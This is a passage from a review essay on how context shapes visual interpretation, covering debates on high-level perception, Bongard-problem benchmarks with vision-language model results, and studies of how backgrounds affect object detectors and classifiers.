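An obvious repair is to store "triangle" along with the fact that it has three sides. Linhares replies that this might solve problems 85 and 91, but it would fail wherever the context divided the same figure into, say, two objects that happen to meet. A longer list of categories wouldn't be complete either, because someone could always draw a figure that fits none of them. (Some of Bongard's irregular shapes would be very hard to describe over the telephone before solving the problem.)

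The only published program for Bongard problems at the time, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano's RF4, used fixed descriptions. It received each drawing as a list of shapes with their properties and reportedly solved 41 problems. So a program can solve some problems using fixed descriptions, although here again people had produced the descriptions.

### What exists and what a program should store

Linhares concludes that in Bongard problems "objects do not exist outside of understanding". He also holds that using fixed descriptions presupposes metaphysical realism, the doctrine that the world divides into objects in exactly one correct way. These claims about what exists are separate from advice about what a program should store.

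A programmer can store one description of an image without believing that it has only one. Saito and Nakano could store "triangle" because it was convenient, and Linhares acknowledges that they weren't defending a theory of cognition. Someone who believes that triangles exist independently of any observer can also write a program that treats a triangle as three segments when a puzzle requires it.

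Linhares draws a firm conclusion about objects only for Bongard problems. He suggests more tentatively that the wider world exists when nobody is looking but that its division into units may not, much as nobody can say exactly when a sand dune begins to exist. Someone designing a vision model doesn't have to settle this. Linhares's practical advice is to give the program the uninterpreted picture, which requires only the narrower result that a program will fail on some problems if it divides the image into objects too early and then discards the image.

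### Separate processes that take turns

Forbus and colleagues, whose group built SME, accept that a comparison can change how people see the things they compare, but deny that this makes describing and comparing inseparable. The lungs and the heart constantly depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying respiration and circulation separately.

SME takes two descriptions, each a set of statements such as "the sun attracts the planet". It first pairs statements that use the same relation. It then rejects combinations that match one item to two others, or that match two statements but not the things they mention. It ranks highest the remaining combinations that preserve whole systems of connected relations. Finally, it carries unmatched statements across as guesses about the other situation. The procedure is the same for atoms, stories and drawings, which is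 why Forbus and colleagues regard comparison as a general process.

Such a process can alternate with others. Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which used SME, received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water but had no theory of heat. It found a similar case in memory, in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and proposed that heat flows in the same way, with temperature in place of pressure. The program then had to find what the heat could flow through, and it extended the comparison using the background fact that an immersed object touches the liquid. By Forbus and colleagues' count, the example involved 88 relations, compared with 15 in one of Copycat's puzzles.

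Forbus and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an experiment by Medin and colleagues, in which people compared an ambiguous creature with either a three-pronged or a four-pronged one. People said that both creatures had three prongs in the first case and four in the second. On this account, early vision registers only some bumps on the outline. The comparison then suggests a number of prongs, and the viewer looks again, either grouping the three similar bumps or treating the fourth bump's different size as irrelevant. Nobody could see six prongs, because the figure doesn't support that reading.

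This is a good answer to the claim that the processes are inseparable, but Forbus and colleagues concede a lot by giving it. A describing process that can be rerun in response to the comparison is very different from the one-way module that Chalmers and colleagues attacked. Forbus and colleagues also say that SME's inputs are *construals*, collections of knowledge that someone might bring to a topic in a particular context, so some use of context has already taken place before SME starts.

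Later statements of the two positions are closer together. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) presents the proposal of Chalmers and colleagues as an addition to the standard list of steps, one that would let programs build descriptions as they go. According to Gentner and Forbus (2025), a comparison can change the description, because a common abstraction may replace the matched relations.

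### A rich description with later selection

Forbus and colleagues assume that people's perceptions and memories are usually far richer than any one task requires. This suggests that one could also reply to Chalmers and colleagues, and to Linhares, that a system could store one rich description and select from it what each task requires.

Chalmers and colleagues come close to accepting this. They think people probably have a single rich representation of DNA in long-term memory, and that context selects the relevant parts. But they deny that the smaller, active description someone uses at a given moment could be fixed.

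Let E(X) be a fixed description of the image X, computed without the context C, and let g be a later step that receives both. The reading is then

P(X, C) = g(E(X), C).

If E gives every image a different description, g can in principle recover X, so some g exists for any P. The pixels themselves are such a description. Context-dependent readings alone therefore don't prove that the encoder must receive the context. A fixed description is certain to fail only if it has lost information that some context requires. If E(X₁) = E(X₂), and some context calls for different answers to X₁ and X₂, no later step can get both right.

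Two crossing lines, for example, can be described as four pieces that meet at a point, each with its direction. A later step can then count four pieces, or join those that continue straight and count two lines. The description "two lines" leaves out whether they cross, so a later step can't recover that from the description alone.

Storing every possible grouping in advance would be impractical. There are five ways to group the three sides of a triangle, but 115,975 ways to group ten strokes. Storing only the strokes and grouping them once the task is known takes much less storage. Lovett (2012) describes a more modest scheme, in which a program can represent an image as groups of objects, single objects, or the parts within each object.

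If a later step does the grouping, though, it is building a description to suit the task. Chalmers and colleagues could reasonably call that step high-level perception and say that this was their point. The remaining disagreement is mostly practical and concerns how much a description of limited size can hold and how easily a later step can use its contents.

### Predictions for an encoder that never sees the task

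Both sides were writing long before vision transformers existed, but their positions have consequences for a network with a fixed encoder.

If Linhares is right, such a network should do well when the task depends on a property of an object that the encoder has already separated from its surroundings, such as the size of a triangle. It should do worse when the task changes where objects begin and end, and giving the encoder the task as an input should help most with these problems.

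Chalmers and colleagues say little about low-level perception in their paper, so they need not predict that the whole network will fail. If the encoder counts as low-level perception, high-level perception could take place in the language model that receives the encoder's output. They would then expect the image's representation inside the language model to change with the question.

On the structure-mapping view, one sufficiently rich set of features should serve many tasks, and errors should come from lost information or poor selection. If the account of the prongs is right, a network that encodes an ambiguous figure only once should do worse than one that can return to the image after a comparison, for instance by encoding an enlarged crop.

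Researchers could distinguish lost information from poor selection by freezing the encoder and training two small classifiers on its features. One would count lines that continue through crossings, and the other would count the pieces between crossings. If both counted accurately on new drawings, the features would support both readings, and a VLM that still gave the wrong count would be failing at a later stage. If one classifier failed, the information might be missing or in a form that a small classifier can't use.

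In the experiment by Ruthardt and colleagues, DINOv2 found small objects far more often when a description guided its encoding, but the result leaves the same uncertainty. DINOv2's original features may have lost the fruit bowl, or may have contained it in a form that the comparison between pictures couldn't use.

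## Tests in which the other images decide what a picture shows

Bongard's original hundred problems appeared in *Pattern Recognition*, whose English edition came out in 1970. Each problem shows two sets of drawings side by side, and the solver has to state in words the rule that separates them. Problem 6 has triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right. In problem 8, shapes in the left-hand set sit towards the right of their frames, and shapes in the right-hand set sit towards the left. In problem 55, which is harder, each shape has a cavity with a small circle near it, and the rule is whether the circle lies to the left or right of the cavity for someone looking out from inside the shape.

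Position alone solves problem 8 but is a distraction in problem 6. The solver can learn this only by comparing the drawings, so these puzzles became the standard test of whether a model uses other images as context.

Someone has to judge whether a written rule is right, which is slow, so most datasets for training models use an easier format in which the solver sees the two sets and then sorts new images into them. Guessing gets half of these right, and a solver can also sort well by using a feature that tends to accompany the rule instead of the rule itself. A score of 75% at sorting therefore measures something different from a score of 43 problems out of 100 at stating rules.

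### Twelve thousand generated puzzles

A hundred problems are far too few to train a neural network, so Nie and colleagues wrote a program that generates new ones. It uses LOGO, a programming language in which a "turtle" leaves a line as it moves across the page. Each shape comes from a short list of commands to draw lines and arcs. The strokes can be plain or zigzagged, or consist of a row of small triangles, circles or squares.

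Bongard-LOGO contains 12,000 problems of three types. In the 3,600 *free-form* problems, the positive drawings (those that obey the rule) share a random sequence of two to nine strokes. Some of the negative drawings differ from them by a single stroke, such as a zigzag in place of a straight line. In the 4,000 *basic shape* problems, the rule is a shape or pair of shapes from 627 categories, such as a fan and a trapezoid. In the 4,400 *abstract* problems, the rule is one of 25 attributes, such as "symmetrical", "convex" or "has four straight lines", or a combination of them.

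This mixture makes context matter more often than the crossing lines alone would suggest. For example, the zigzag sides of a trapezoid may distinguish the two sets in a free-form problem, but in a basic shape problem the solver has to ignore the zigzags and treat the sides as straight.

Nie and colleagues trained several models on 9,300 problems and tested them on four sets of new ones. The best models used *meta-learning*, which means they practised on thousands of small puzzles to get better at learning from a few examples. Twelve people also did 20 problems from each test set. The researchers called six of them "experts" because they had taken the time to understand the instructions, usually 30 to 60 minutes, and called the other six "amateurs" because they had skimmed or ignored them.

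| Test set | What is new | Best model of 2020 | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Shapes one stroke longer than any in training | 66.3% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Basic shape | New pairs of shapes | 73.3% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Abstract, new combinations | New pairs of familiar attributes | 63.9% | 90.7%* | 71.0%* |
| Abstract, new attribute | "Has eight straight lines" | 65.4% | 90.7%* | 71.0%* |

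*People received one combined score for the two abstract sets.

An ordinary image classifier, trained without meta-learning, scored between 52% and 58%, barely better than guessing. The experts scored far higher than every model. But on the abstract problems, which include the crossing lines, the amateurs scored 71.0%, only six or seven points above the best models. The human figures are rough because each group had six people.

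Nie and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from context. They trained and tested the models on free-form problems alone, where a shape rarely needs more than one reading. The best test score rose from 66.3% to 74.5%, as we would expect if changing readings is hard for these models. However, they used 12,000 free-form problems, compared with 3,600 in the full benchmark, so the models also had much more practice at this type of problem. The experts' score of 92.1% was still nearly 18 points higher, so most of the gap remained when context mattered less.

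The four test scores also don't show how well models handle drawings that need opposite readings in different problems, which are the most relevant cases here. Nie and colleagues did not report a separate score for them. A model that always read lines as continuing through crossings might lose only a few points overall.

### Comparing each image with the rest of the puzzle

In *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023) found a simpler reason for some of the low scores: many of the models extracted features from each image separately and never adjusted them based on the whole puzzle.

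The main illustration comes from Bongard-HOI, a dataset of photographs of people using objects. In one puzzle the rule is "read laptop". The positive photographs show people reading from a laptop, and the negative ones show people doing something else with one. An encoder that processes one photograph at a time will probably represent the laptop strongly in all of them, but a person who looks at the whole puzzle soon realizes that the laptop doesn't distinguish the two groups.

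The correction that Raghuraman and colleagues propose needs no training. An encoder first converts each image into features without seeing the others. For every feature, the program then computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, over the puzzle's twelve labelled images. It replaces each value f with

(f − μ) / σ.

It does the same to the new image, using the μ and σ of the other twelve. A simple classifier then assigns the new image to the positive or negative set, for instance to whichever has the closer average.

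Here is an example with invented numbers and only two features. "Laptop" is high in every image, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and happens to be slightly higher in the positives. "Reading" is 2 in every positive and 0 in every negative, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The new photograph shows someone reading from a laptop that is partly out of the frame.

| | Laptop, before | Reading, before | Laptop, after | Reading, after |
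|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average positive | 53 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average negative | 47 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| New photograph | 47 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |

Before the correction, the new photograph is 6 units from the average positive and 2 units from the average negative, so the classifier puts it in the wrong set. The laptop feature decides the matter only because its numbers are larger. After the correction, the distances are 1.2 and 2, and the classifier gets it right. (In a real encoder, "laptop" would be spread over many features, none of which has a name.)

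In the earlier formula g(E(X), C), the context C reaches the later step g as μ and σ. If accuracy improves, the encoder's features must already have contained the information, and the classifier was failing to use it.

On Bongard-LOGO, the accuracy of the classifier that compares averages rose from 67.1% to 73.0%. A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets, improved from 69.2% to 74.0%, and a classifier that uses the most similar images improved from 64.4% to 74.2%. Raghuraman and colleagues reached their best result, 75.3%, by adding a small transformer trained on many puzzles. It receives the standardized features of some of a puzzle's images and learns to predict the boundary that an SVM would draw using all the images.

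Raghuraman and colleagues acknowledge that later methods with larger encoders have reached about 80%. They also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from 2024, which scored 65.0%, roughly what the specialized models scored in 2020.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the photographs in Bongard-HOI, the three classifiers improved by 1.5 to 6 points. The SVM did just as well with the mean and spread of the whole training set (71.2%) as with the puzzle's own (71.0%), so its gain seems to have come from putting the features on a common scale rather than from the context. The classifier that uses the most similar images did clearly better with the puzzle's own statistics (69.4%, against 65.9%). On a collection of about 200 classic problems, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 points, although the encoder there had trained only on Bongard-LOGO.

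I think the Bongard-LOGO result is good evidence that selection was part of the problem, but the method is limited in an obvious way.

Standardization rescales features but can't regroup the parts of a drawing. If no combination of the encoder's features distinguishes four continuous lines from six separate ones, rescaling the features won't distinguish them either.

### Written characters and realistic images

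Generated line drawings look rather alike, so Spratley, Ehinger and Miller (2023) turned to the world's writing systems for more varied material in *Unicode Analogies*. The solver sees rows of characters that follow a pattern and chooses the character that completes it. One character can illustrate several concepts. An 8, for example, could stand for "two enclosed spaces", "symmetrical" or "no straight lines", and only the neighbouring characters show which is relevant. The researchers designed the puzzles to challenge the assumption, which Linhares also disputes, that an object can be seen in only one way.

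*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, ICLR 2026) contains 5,400 problems that express Bongard's own concepts in realistic generated images, which the researchers checked by hand. The VLMs they tested could recognize coarse concepts but struggled with fine ones. This makes it less likely that models fail on the original problems only because they have seen too few black-and-white diagrams.

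### Vision-language models on the original hundred

VLMs can attempt the original task because they answer in words. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025) gave eight VLMs all hundred problems, three times each. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 25 each, and the other four solved 16 or fewer.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of 99 problems. They then built a system in which the model proposes twelve rules, using the solutions to a few other problems as examples, and writes short programs to test each rule on the drawings.

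Problem 11, which separates elongated shapes from compact ones, shows why this might help. A program can easily calculate how compact a shape is, but the model would have to guess the cutoff between the two groups. The program therefore leaves the cutoff unset, and a search procedure finds the value that best separates the labelled drawings. If a program labels at least 90% of those drawings correctly, the system can use it to sort the others. If no program does, the model classifies the images directly. With this system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 problems, and GPT-4o went from 24 to 31.

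Wüst and colleagues also recruited people online and analysed the answers of 20 who had attempted the same 99 problems. These participants solved 47 on average. The top five averaged about 63, and the best person solved 68. Claude with programs beat the average participant but not the best ones.

The average depends heavily on who takes part, though. In an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, five people solved an average of 42 of the first 49 problems (leaving out problem 1), while the online participants solved 20. The laboratory participants were university students and had to spend at least two minutes on a problem before they could skip it, whereas the online participants gave up after 49 seconds on average. A model that beats the online average could still be far behind people who are trying hard.

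People and models also succeed on different kinds of problems. o1 solved 77% of the problems about concepts such as convexity, compared with 54% for the online participants. On problems about spatial relations, o1 solved 17% and the participants solved 46%. All 20 people solved problem 84, and 18 of them solved problem 8, which none of the eight models solved in any attempt.

These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Wüst and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with Bongard's own solution, while Langenfeld and colleagues used two human raters, so the one-problem difference between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not show that either model is better.

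### Could the models have memorized the answers?

The original problems and their solutions have been on the web for years, so a model might recognize a problem and recall its published rule. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for memorization by swapping the two sides. If triangles were the positive examples and quadrilaterals the negative ones, the quadrilaterals became the positive examples. A model that had memorized which drawings belong on the positive side should do worse after the swap.

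The scores barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 83.5% to 83.8%, and GPT-4o went from 77.5% to 77.1%. Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that memorization doesn't fully explain the models' performance.

But they ran this test on a different task from the one where the model might have recalled published solutions. Here the prompt gave the model the correct rule and five labelled pairs of drawings, and the model only had to sort the sixth pair. The test is reasonable evidence that the model hadn't memorized the labels, but it doesn't show how many of the 44 rules Claude found by looking at the drawings.

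A better check would use new drawings for the same rules, or new rules altogether. If the model did much better on the old drawings than on new ones of similar difficulty, that would suggest it had memorized the old ones.

Some of o1's results suggest that it may have remembered the answers. In problem 18, where the shapes on one side have a narrow neck, o1 stated the rule correctly in all three attempts. Yet when it was given the rule and had to sort the drawings one at a time, it got only half of them right. However, all eight models scored close to chance on this sorting task, and a language model had written the question, so the question itself may have been bad.

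### Poor sight, missing ideas and bad choices

A model that gets a Bongard problem wrong may have misjudged a detail in the drawings. It may have failed to generate the right rule, or generated it and then selected another. Or it may have interpreted each drawing without using the others. Each of these failures scores zero, so overall accuracy doesn't show which one occurred.

Wüst and colleagues partly separated a model's ability to see the drawings from its ability to think of rules. To test sight, they showed the model one drawing at a time and asked which of the problem's two correct descriptions applied to it. To test whether it could think of the rule, they asked for 20 possible rules and counted the problem as solved if the right one was among them. They also ran multiple-choice versions, in which the model had to pick the correct pair of rules from all 100 or from a list of ten.

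Some concepts are clearly hard for the models to see. Problem 16 separates spirals that turn clockwise from spirals that turn anticlockwise. None of the models found the rule. Even when given it, they sorted between 44% and 64% of the drawings correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Comparing the drawings won't help a model that can't tell which way a spiral turns.

Even the best model at this task, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted every drawing correctly in only 30 of the problems. This criterion is strict, since a model that judged 95% of single drawings correctly, with independent errors, would get all twelve right only 54% of the time.

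The models failed differently on Problem 8. When given the rule, seven of the eight sorted every drawing correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 94% correctly, so they could evidently see whether a shape was on the left or the right. But none of them found the rule themselves or chose it from the list of 100. Even with ten options, o1 chose it only once in three attempts. Poor perception of individual drawings therefore doesn't explain the failure, and difficulty thinking of possible rules can't fully explain it.

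The layout of the drawings is unlikely to explain most of the failures. In the original task, the models saw all twelve drawings on one sheet, but when Wüst and colleagues gave two of the models twelve separate images, their overall scores hardly changed. Layout could still matter for a problem about position, because a shape on the right of its own frame may be on the left of the sheet.

The models were better at suggesting rules than at settling on one. o1 included the right rule among its 20 suggestions for 72 problems but solved only 44 in at least two of three attempts. For LLaVA-OneVision, a weaker open model, the figures were 32 and 5. With 20 guesses per problem, some of the correct ones may have been lucky. Still, the gap suggests that many errors occur when the model checks its ideas against the drawings. The improvement Langenfeld and colleagues achieved with programs also suggests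 this, although their system had several attempts at each problem and examples of other solutions.

Sometimes the model never proposes the right idea, as in Problem 75, where the answer depends on whether a triangle lies on the inner or outer side of a curve. According to Langenfeld and colleagues, the VLMs did about as well as people, or better, on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes. But the model in their system never proposed combining the two concepts, so the programs had nothing useful to check.

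A model can score well on multiple-choice questions despite this weakness. o1 chose the correct rule for the spirals from the list of 100 in all three attempts, even though it sorted only half of the spirals correctly. Perhaps it recognized the drawings as spirals and chose the option that mentioned them.

A newer model shows the same gap between choosing a rule and stating one. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested GPT-6-Sol in October 2026 on thousands of new computer-generated Bongard problems. The model chose the right rule from a list 68.8% of the time but stated it correctly only 21.3% of the time. On problems whose rule combined two conditions, the figures were 84.1% and 5.3%. Some negative drawings in those problems met one condition but not the other, so a correct statement had to include both. Choosing may have been easier because noticing either condition could be enough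 to rule out the other options.

GPT-6-Sol evidently understood the rules themselves but had difficulty inferring them from the images. When Xu and colleagues gave it a rule in words and asked it to write a program that draws examples and counterexamples, about 85% of the resulting scenes were correct.

The 5.3% calls for some caution because a small language model marked the written answers. It agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 400, but the remaining 6% is larger than the score being measured. Small models that Xu and colleagues had trained on these puzzles sometimes beat GPT-6-Sol at stating rules, possibly in part because they had learned the wording of the expected answers.

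### Is the context itself the problem?

Failure to use the context is the hardest of these explanations to test, because the test needs problems in which the same kind of figure must be read differently. The original hundred problems include a few of these. For example, Linhares's triangle is one object in problem 6 and three line segments in problem 91. o1 solved problem 6 in two of three attempts and problem 91 in all three, so it could produce both readings, unless it remembered the answers.

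The results for crossing lines are less encouraging. o1 never stated the rule for problem 85, where lines continue through a crossing, or for problem 87, where crossings split them. When it could choose from all 100 rules, it picked the right one every time for problem 85 but never for problem 87. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs solved problem 85 by describing the drawings as having at most three line segments. For problem 87, it proposed an incorrect rule about angles.

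We'd expect this from models that treat lines as continuous by default and fail to notice when a puzzle requires splitting them. But problem 87 may be harder for other reasons. Only 4 of the 20 online participants solved it, compared with 8 for problem 85, and the two problems use different drawings. To show that the context makes the difference, an experimenter would have to put the same drawing into both puzzles and require a correct answer in each.

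## How surroundings change the object a model recognises

Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, used a pair of blurred street pictures to show how much a scene contributes to recognition. Observers described a dark smudge lying along the road as a car. When the same smudge was rotated 90 degrees to stand upright and moved, they described it as a pedestrian. Without the blur, people correctly recognized the rotated car.

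This is an imperfect example of context because the rotation changes the object's own pixels. A later version keeps the blob fixed and changes only its surroundings, so the same blob can look like a plate, a phone or a shoe.

### When the scene should decide

Relying on the scene is often the right thing to do, and Bayes' rule shows how much to rely on it. If an object's appearance depends only on what the object is, then

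P(object | appearance, scene) ∝ P(appearance | object) × P(object | scene).

The first factor is how well the object would explain what the viewer sees, and the second is how common the object is in such a scene. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the viewer multiplies the two factors for each candidate object and scales the results to add up to one. In Torralba and Sinha's more general formula, appearance can also depend on the scene, since lighting and pose vary from place to place.

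Suppose the scene makes a car nine times as likely as a pedestrian. If the blob fits both equally well, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the probability of a car is 90%. If the view is clear and the object's appearance favours a pedestrian by 50 to 1, the odds of a car fall to 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%. The best answer switches to "pedestrian" once the evidence for a pedestrian exceeds 9 to 1, so a model that still answers "car" at 50 to 1 has given the scene too much weight.

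When an experiment puts a clearly visible object in an odd place, a model should give it the same label on almost any background, so a different answer is an unwanted change. With a tiny or blurred object, even an ideal observer would rely partly on the background, and it would lose some accuracy because the experimenter has chosen pairings that ordinary photographs rarely contain. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that a model weighs the scene badly.

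A classifier can often identify an object from its surroundings alone. In *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, Borji (2020) trained one classifier on objects and another only on the area around them, using photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. The first classifier named 87% of the objects correctly, and the second named 70%.

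### People and networks in 2019

Psychologists had studied scene context long before these networks existed. In 1975 Palmer found that after seeing a kitchen counter, people identified a loaf of bread more accurately and an object that didn't suit the scene, such as a bass drum, less accurately. In 1982 Biederman and collaborators reported that how well people detected an object in a brief glimpse depended on whether its position, size and means of support were plausible.

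These results don't show that the scene changed what people saw. Oliva and Torralba's *The role of context in object recognition* describes an objection by Hollingworth and Henderson, who attributed the earlier effects to a response bias. Someone who has just seen a kitchen may simply be more inclined to answer "bread". This objection matters less for the Bayesian account, because that account describes the best answer, not the stage at which the scene affects the answer.

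The account predicts that context matters most when the object is hard to see. Li, Parikh and Chen (2011) cite a study by Parikh and colleagues in which people needed context only when information about appearance was poor.

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) tested how surroundings affect object recognition in people and neural networks. They marked the position of an object, showed the photograph for a fifth of a second, and asked people to name the object in one word. When the photograph showed only the object, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Adding the rest of the picture made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest.

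People recognised objects as well with moderately blurred surroundings as with the originals, but lost the benefit of context when the blur became severe. Artificial textures that matched the photograph's low-level statistics didn't help, so people needed something closer to a recognisable scene.

Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs. Backgrounds from photographs of the same kind of object helped people recognise small objects, while mismatched backgrounds made people less accurate than no background. The researchers built CATNet, a network that processes an enlarged view of the object alongside the whole picture. They trained it only on unaltered photographs, and it showed the same pattern as people.

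In this experiment people averaged 43% and CATNet 44%, but those scores aren't really comparable because people could type any word, whereas the networks chose from 55 labels. It is better to compare how accuracy changed across conditions, where CATNet's results had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. YOLO3, a widely used detector at the time, scored 19%. All these networks are now old, so the study is mainly useful for its human data and for showing that a mismatched scene can mislead people too.

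### Detectors that stop reporting the object

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) varied the degree of mismatch between objects and their surroundings. It tested five object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object they find and label it. A detector can therefore fail by giving an object the wrong label or by drawing no box around it.

To measure how well an object o suits a type of scene s, they used *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

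NPMI(o, s) = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / [−log P(o, s)].

Here P(o, s) is the share of all images that show the object in that type of scene, P(o) is the share that show the object in any scene, and P(s) is the share that show that type of scene, with or without the object. The result ranges from −1, for an object and scene that never occur together, to 1, and is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict.

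Suppose 10% of images contain an umbrella and 1% show a beach. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of images would show both. If 0.5% actually do, the NPMI is log 5 / log 200, or about 0.30. In the researchers' data from about 1.8 million photographs, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about zero with the inside of a pub, and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

In the main experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 photographs that each contained a single object and pasted the object onto 30 new backgrounds, from badly matched to well matched. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227% over the original photographs, depending on the detector. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and wrong boxes, fell to between 78% and 93% of its original level.

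False detections fell by 33% to 61%, which suggests that the detectors missed the object more often than they mislabelled it. However, the new backgrounds were chosen because they contained no detectable objects, so they also gave the detectors fewer things to mistake for an object.

A second measurement is more convincing. The researchers checked whether a detector had produced any box that overlapped the object sufficiently, even one with very low confidence. They then compared the results with those for the original photographs:

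| NPMI of object and background | Change in share of objects with a candidate box | Change in confidence when a box existed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Boxes disappeared altogether, most often on the worst-matched backgrounds but also on the best-matched ones. These losses were larger than the drop in confidence, so the detectors had not merely become less sure.

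Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of appearances for an object in a familiar setting. A detector trained on many images of cows in fields may be sensitive to a pasted cow whose size or lighting is wrong for the field. The curve kept a similar shape across five methods of blending the object into the background, so crude cut-out edges don't seem to cause it.

But the same peak appeared in unaltered COCO photographs, where size and lighting are correct, so mistakes in pasting can't explain it. Detectors did best on objects that occurred in their scenes about as often as chance predicts. Average precision was 23% to 35% lower for the least compatible fifth of objects and 6% to 14% lower for the most compatible fifth. These differences could arise because the groups contained different objects. Forks and cups, for instance, are strongly associated with kitchens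 and restaurants, and they are often small and partly hidden. The study can't rule this out because it didn't compare the same objects across the five groups of real photographs.

The benchmark also includes a test similar to the blob demonstration. Rotating an object within its original scene reduced average precision to 57% of its original level, while moving it without rotating it reduced precision to 94%. People can recognize a car on its side in a sharp picture, so this is a real weakness. However, the scene may have little to do with it, since a detector trained mostly on upright cars could perform poorly on rotated ones against any background.

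### Recognition and semantic distance

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found a simpler curve, in which accuracy only falls. They tested 35 image classifiers on composite images. To make these, they removed the original objects from photographs, filled the gaps with software, and pasted in other objects at random positions. The main experiment used 953,862 composites.

Their measure of mismatch comes from the classifiers themselves. In the last step, a classifier multiplies an image's features by a list of weights for each label and adds up the results to get that label's score. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights for labels i and j, the distance between them is

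D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|),

which is small when the two lists point in similar directions. Bersch and colleagues averaged this over ten classifiers, after putting the distances on a common scale. For each composite, they took the distance between the pasted object and the object that had originally been there. A background that once held a bird is therefore close to other birds, whether or not those birds live in such a place.

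Every model became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the nearest objects and the farthest, with an average drop of 14.5. The average drop was still 9.9 points after adjusting for the objects' position and size, and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others.

This steady decline is an average over 260 backgrounds, and on 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were natural scenes, while the exceptions were more often places such as roads and rooms. Bersch and colleagues hypothesise that this is because almost anything can plausibly turn up in a room.

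### Looking for the lost object inside the network

A classifier might give the wrong label because it failed to detect the object, or because it detected the object but still produced a label that suited the background. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. An additional token, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final label.

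They applied the model's last classification step to each patch separately, a technique known as the *logit lens*, to see which label each patch would get. When the model's final answer was wrong, they called the case "found but lost" if at least 20 patches got the correct label, and "no detection" if fewer did.

In the found-but-lost cases, the correct label was among the model's top five answers 98.7% of the time. In the last stage of processing, the patches moved further towards the correct label while the CLS token moved away from it. This looks like a failure to combine the evidence, which Bersch and colleagues call *aggregation failure*.

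The researchers then tested whether the evidence could be recovered, using a simple rule that replaced the model's first choice with its second when the two scores were close, the labels were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second choice formed a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although the researchers had chosen the rule's settings on the same images. With the same settings, accuracy on four other transformers rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

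Aggregation failure is probably the smaller part of the problem, though. ViT-B/16 answered correctly on 57.2% of the composites. It found the object but lost it in 14.1%, and failed to detect it in the other 28.7%, about twice as many. The no-detection cases also account for most of the decline with distance, while the share of found-but-lost cases changed only modestly.

This agrees fairly well with the missing boxes in ContextShift. In both studies, most of the loss occurred where the model showed little sign of the object. However, the logit lens can miss information. The model learned its final step for the CLS token, not for individual patches, so a patch could contain evidence of the object in a form that this step can't use.

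### Why one curve peaks and the other falls

The two studies seem to disagree about familiar surroundings. In ContextShift, the best-matched backgrounds do some harm, while in the semantic-distance study, the nearest backgrounds are the best. The studies tested different kinds of model, but the difference in what they measured is probably more important.

NPMI measures which objects tend to occur in which places, while classifier distance measures how differently a network treats two labels. Pairs that match well on one scale can therefore be far apart on the other. A toaster and a loaf of bread are often found in the same kitchen, but a classifier may give them very different weights. A polar bear and a brown bear look alike but seldom share a landscape.

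Bersch and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters by sorting the same composites, with the same model answers, using other measures. Accuracy fell as distance grew when they used measures based on telling labels apart, including three from networks that had no part in the original measure. But when they measured how similar example photographs of two classes looked, accuracy fell and then recovered, ending about two points above its starting level. Distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like tree of concepts, also gave a U-shaped curve.

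Zlotnikov and colleagues found something similar when they replaced NPMI with the raw frequency with which an object and a scene occur together. Average precision rose steeply at first, then levelled off, and no longer dropped where object and scene were well matched.

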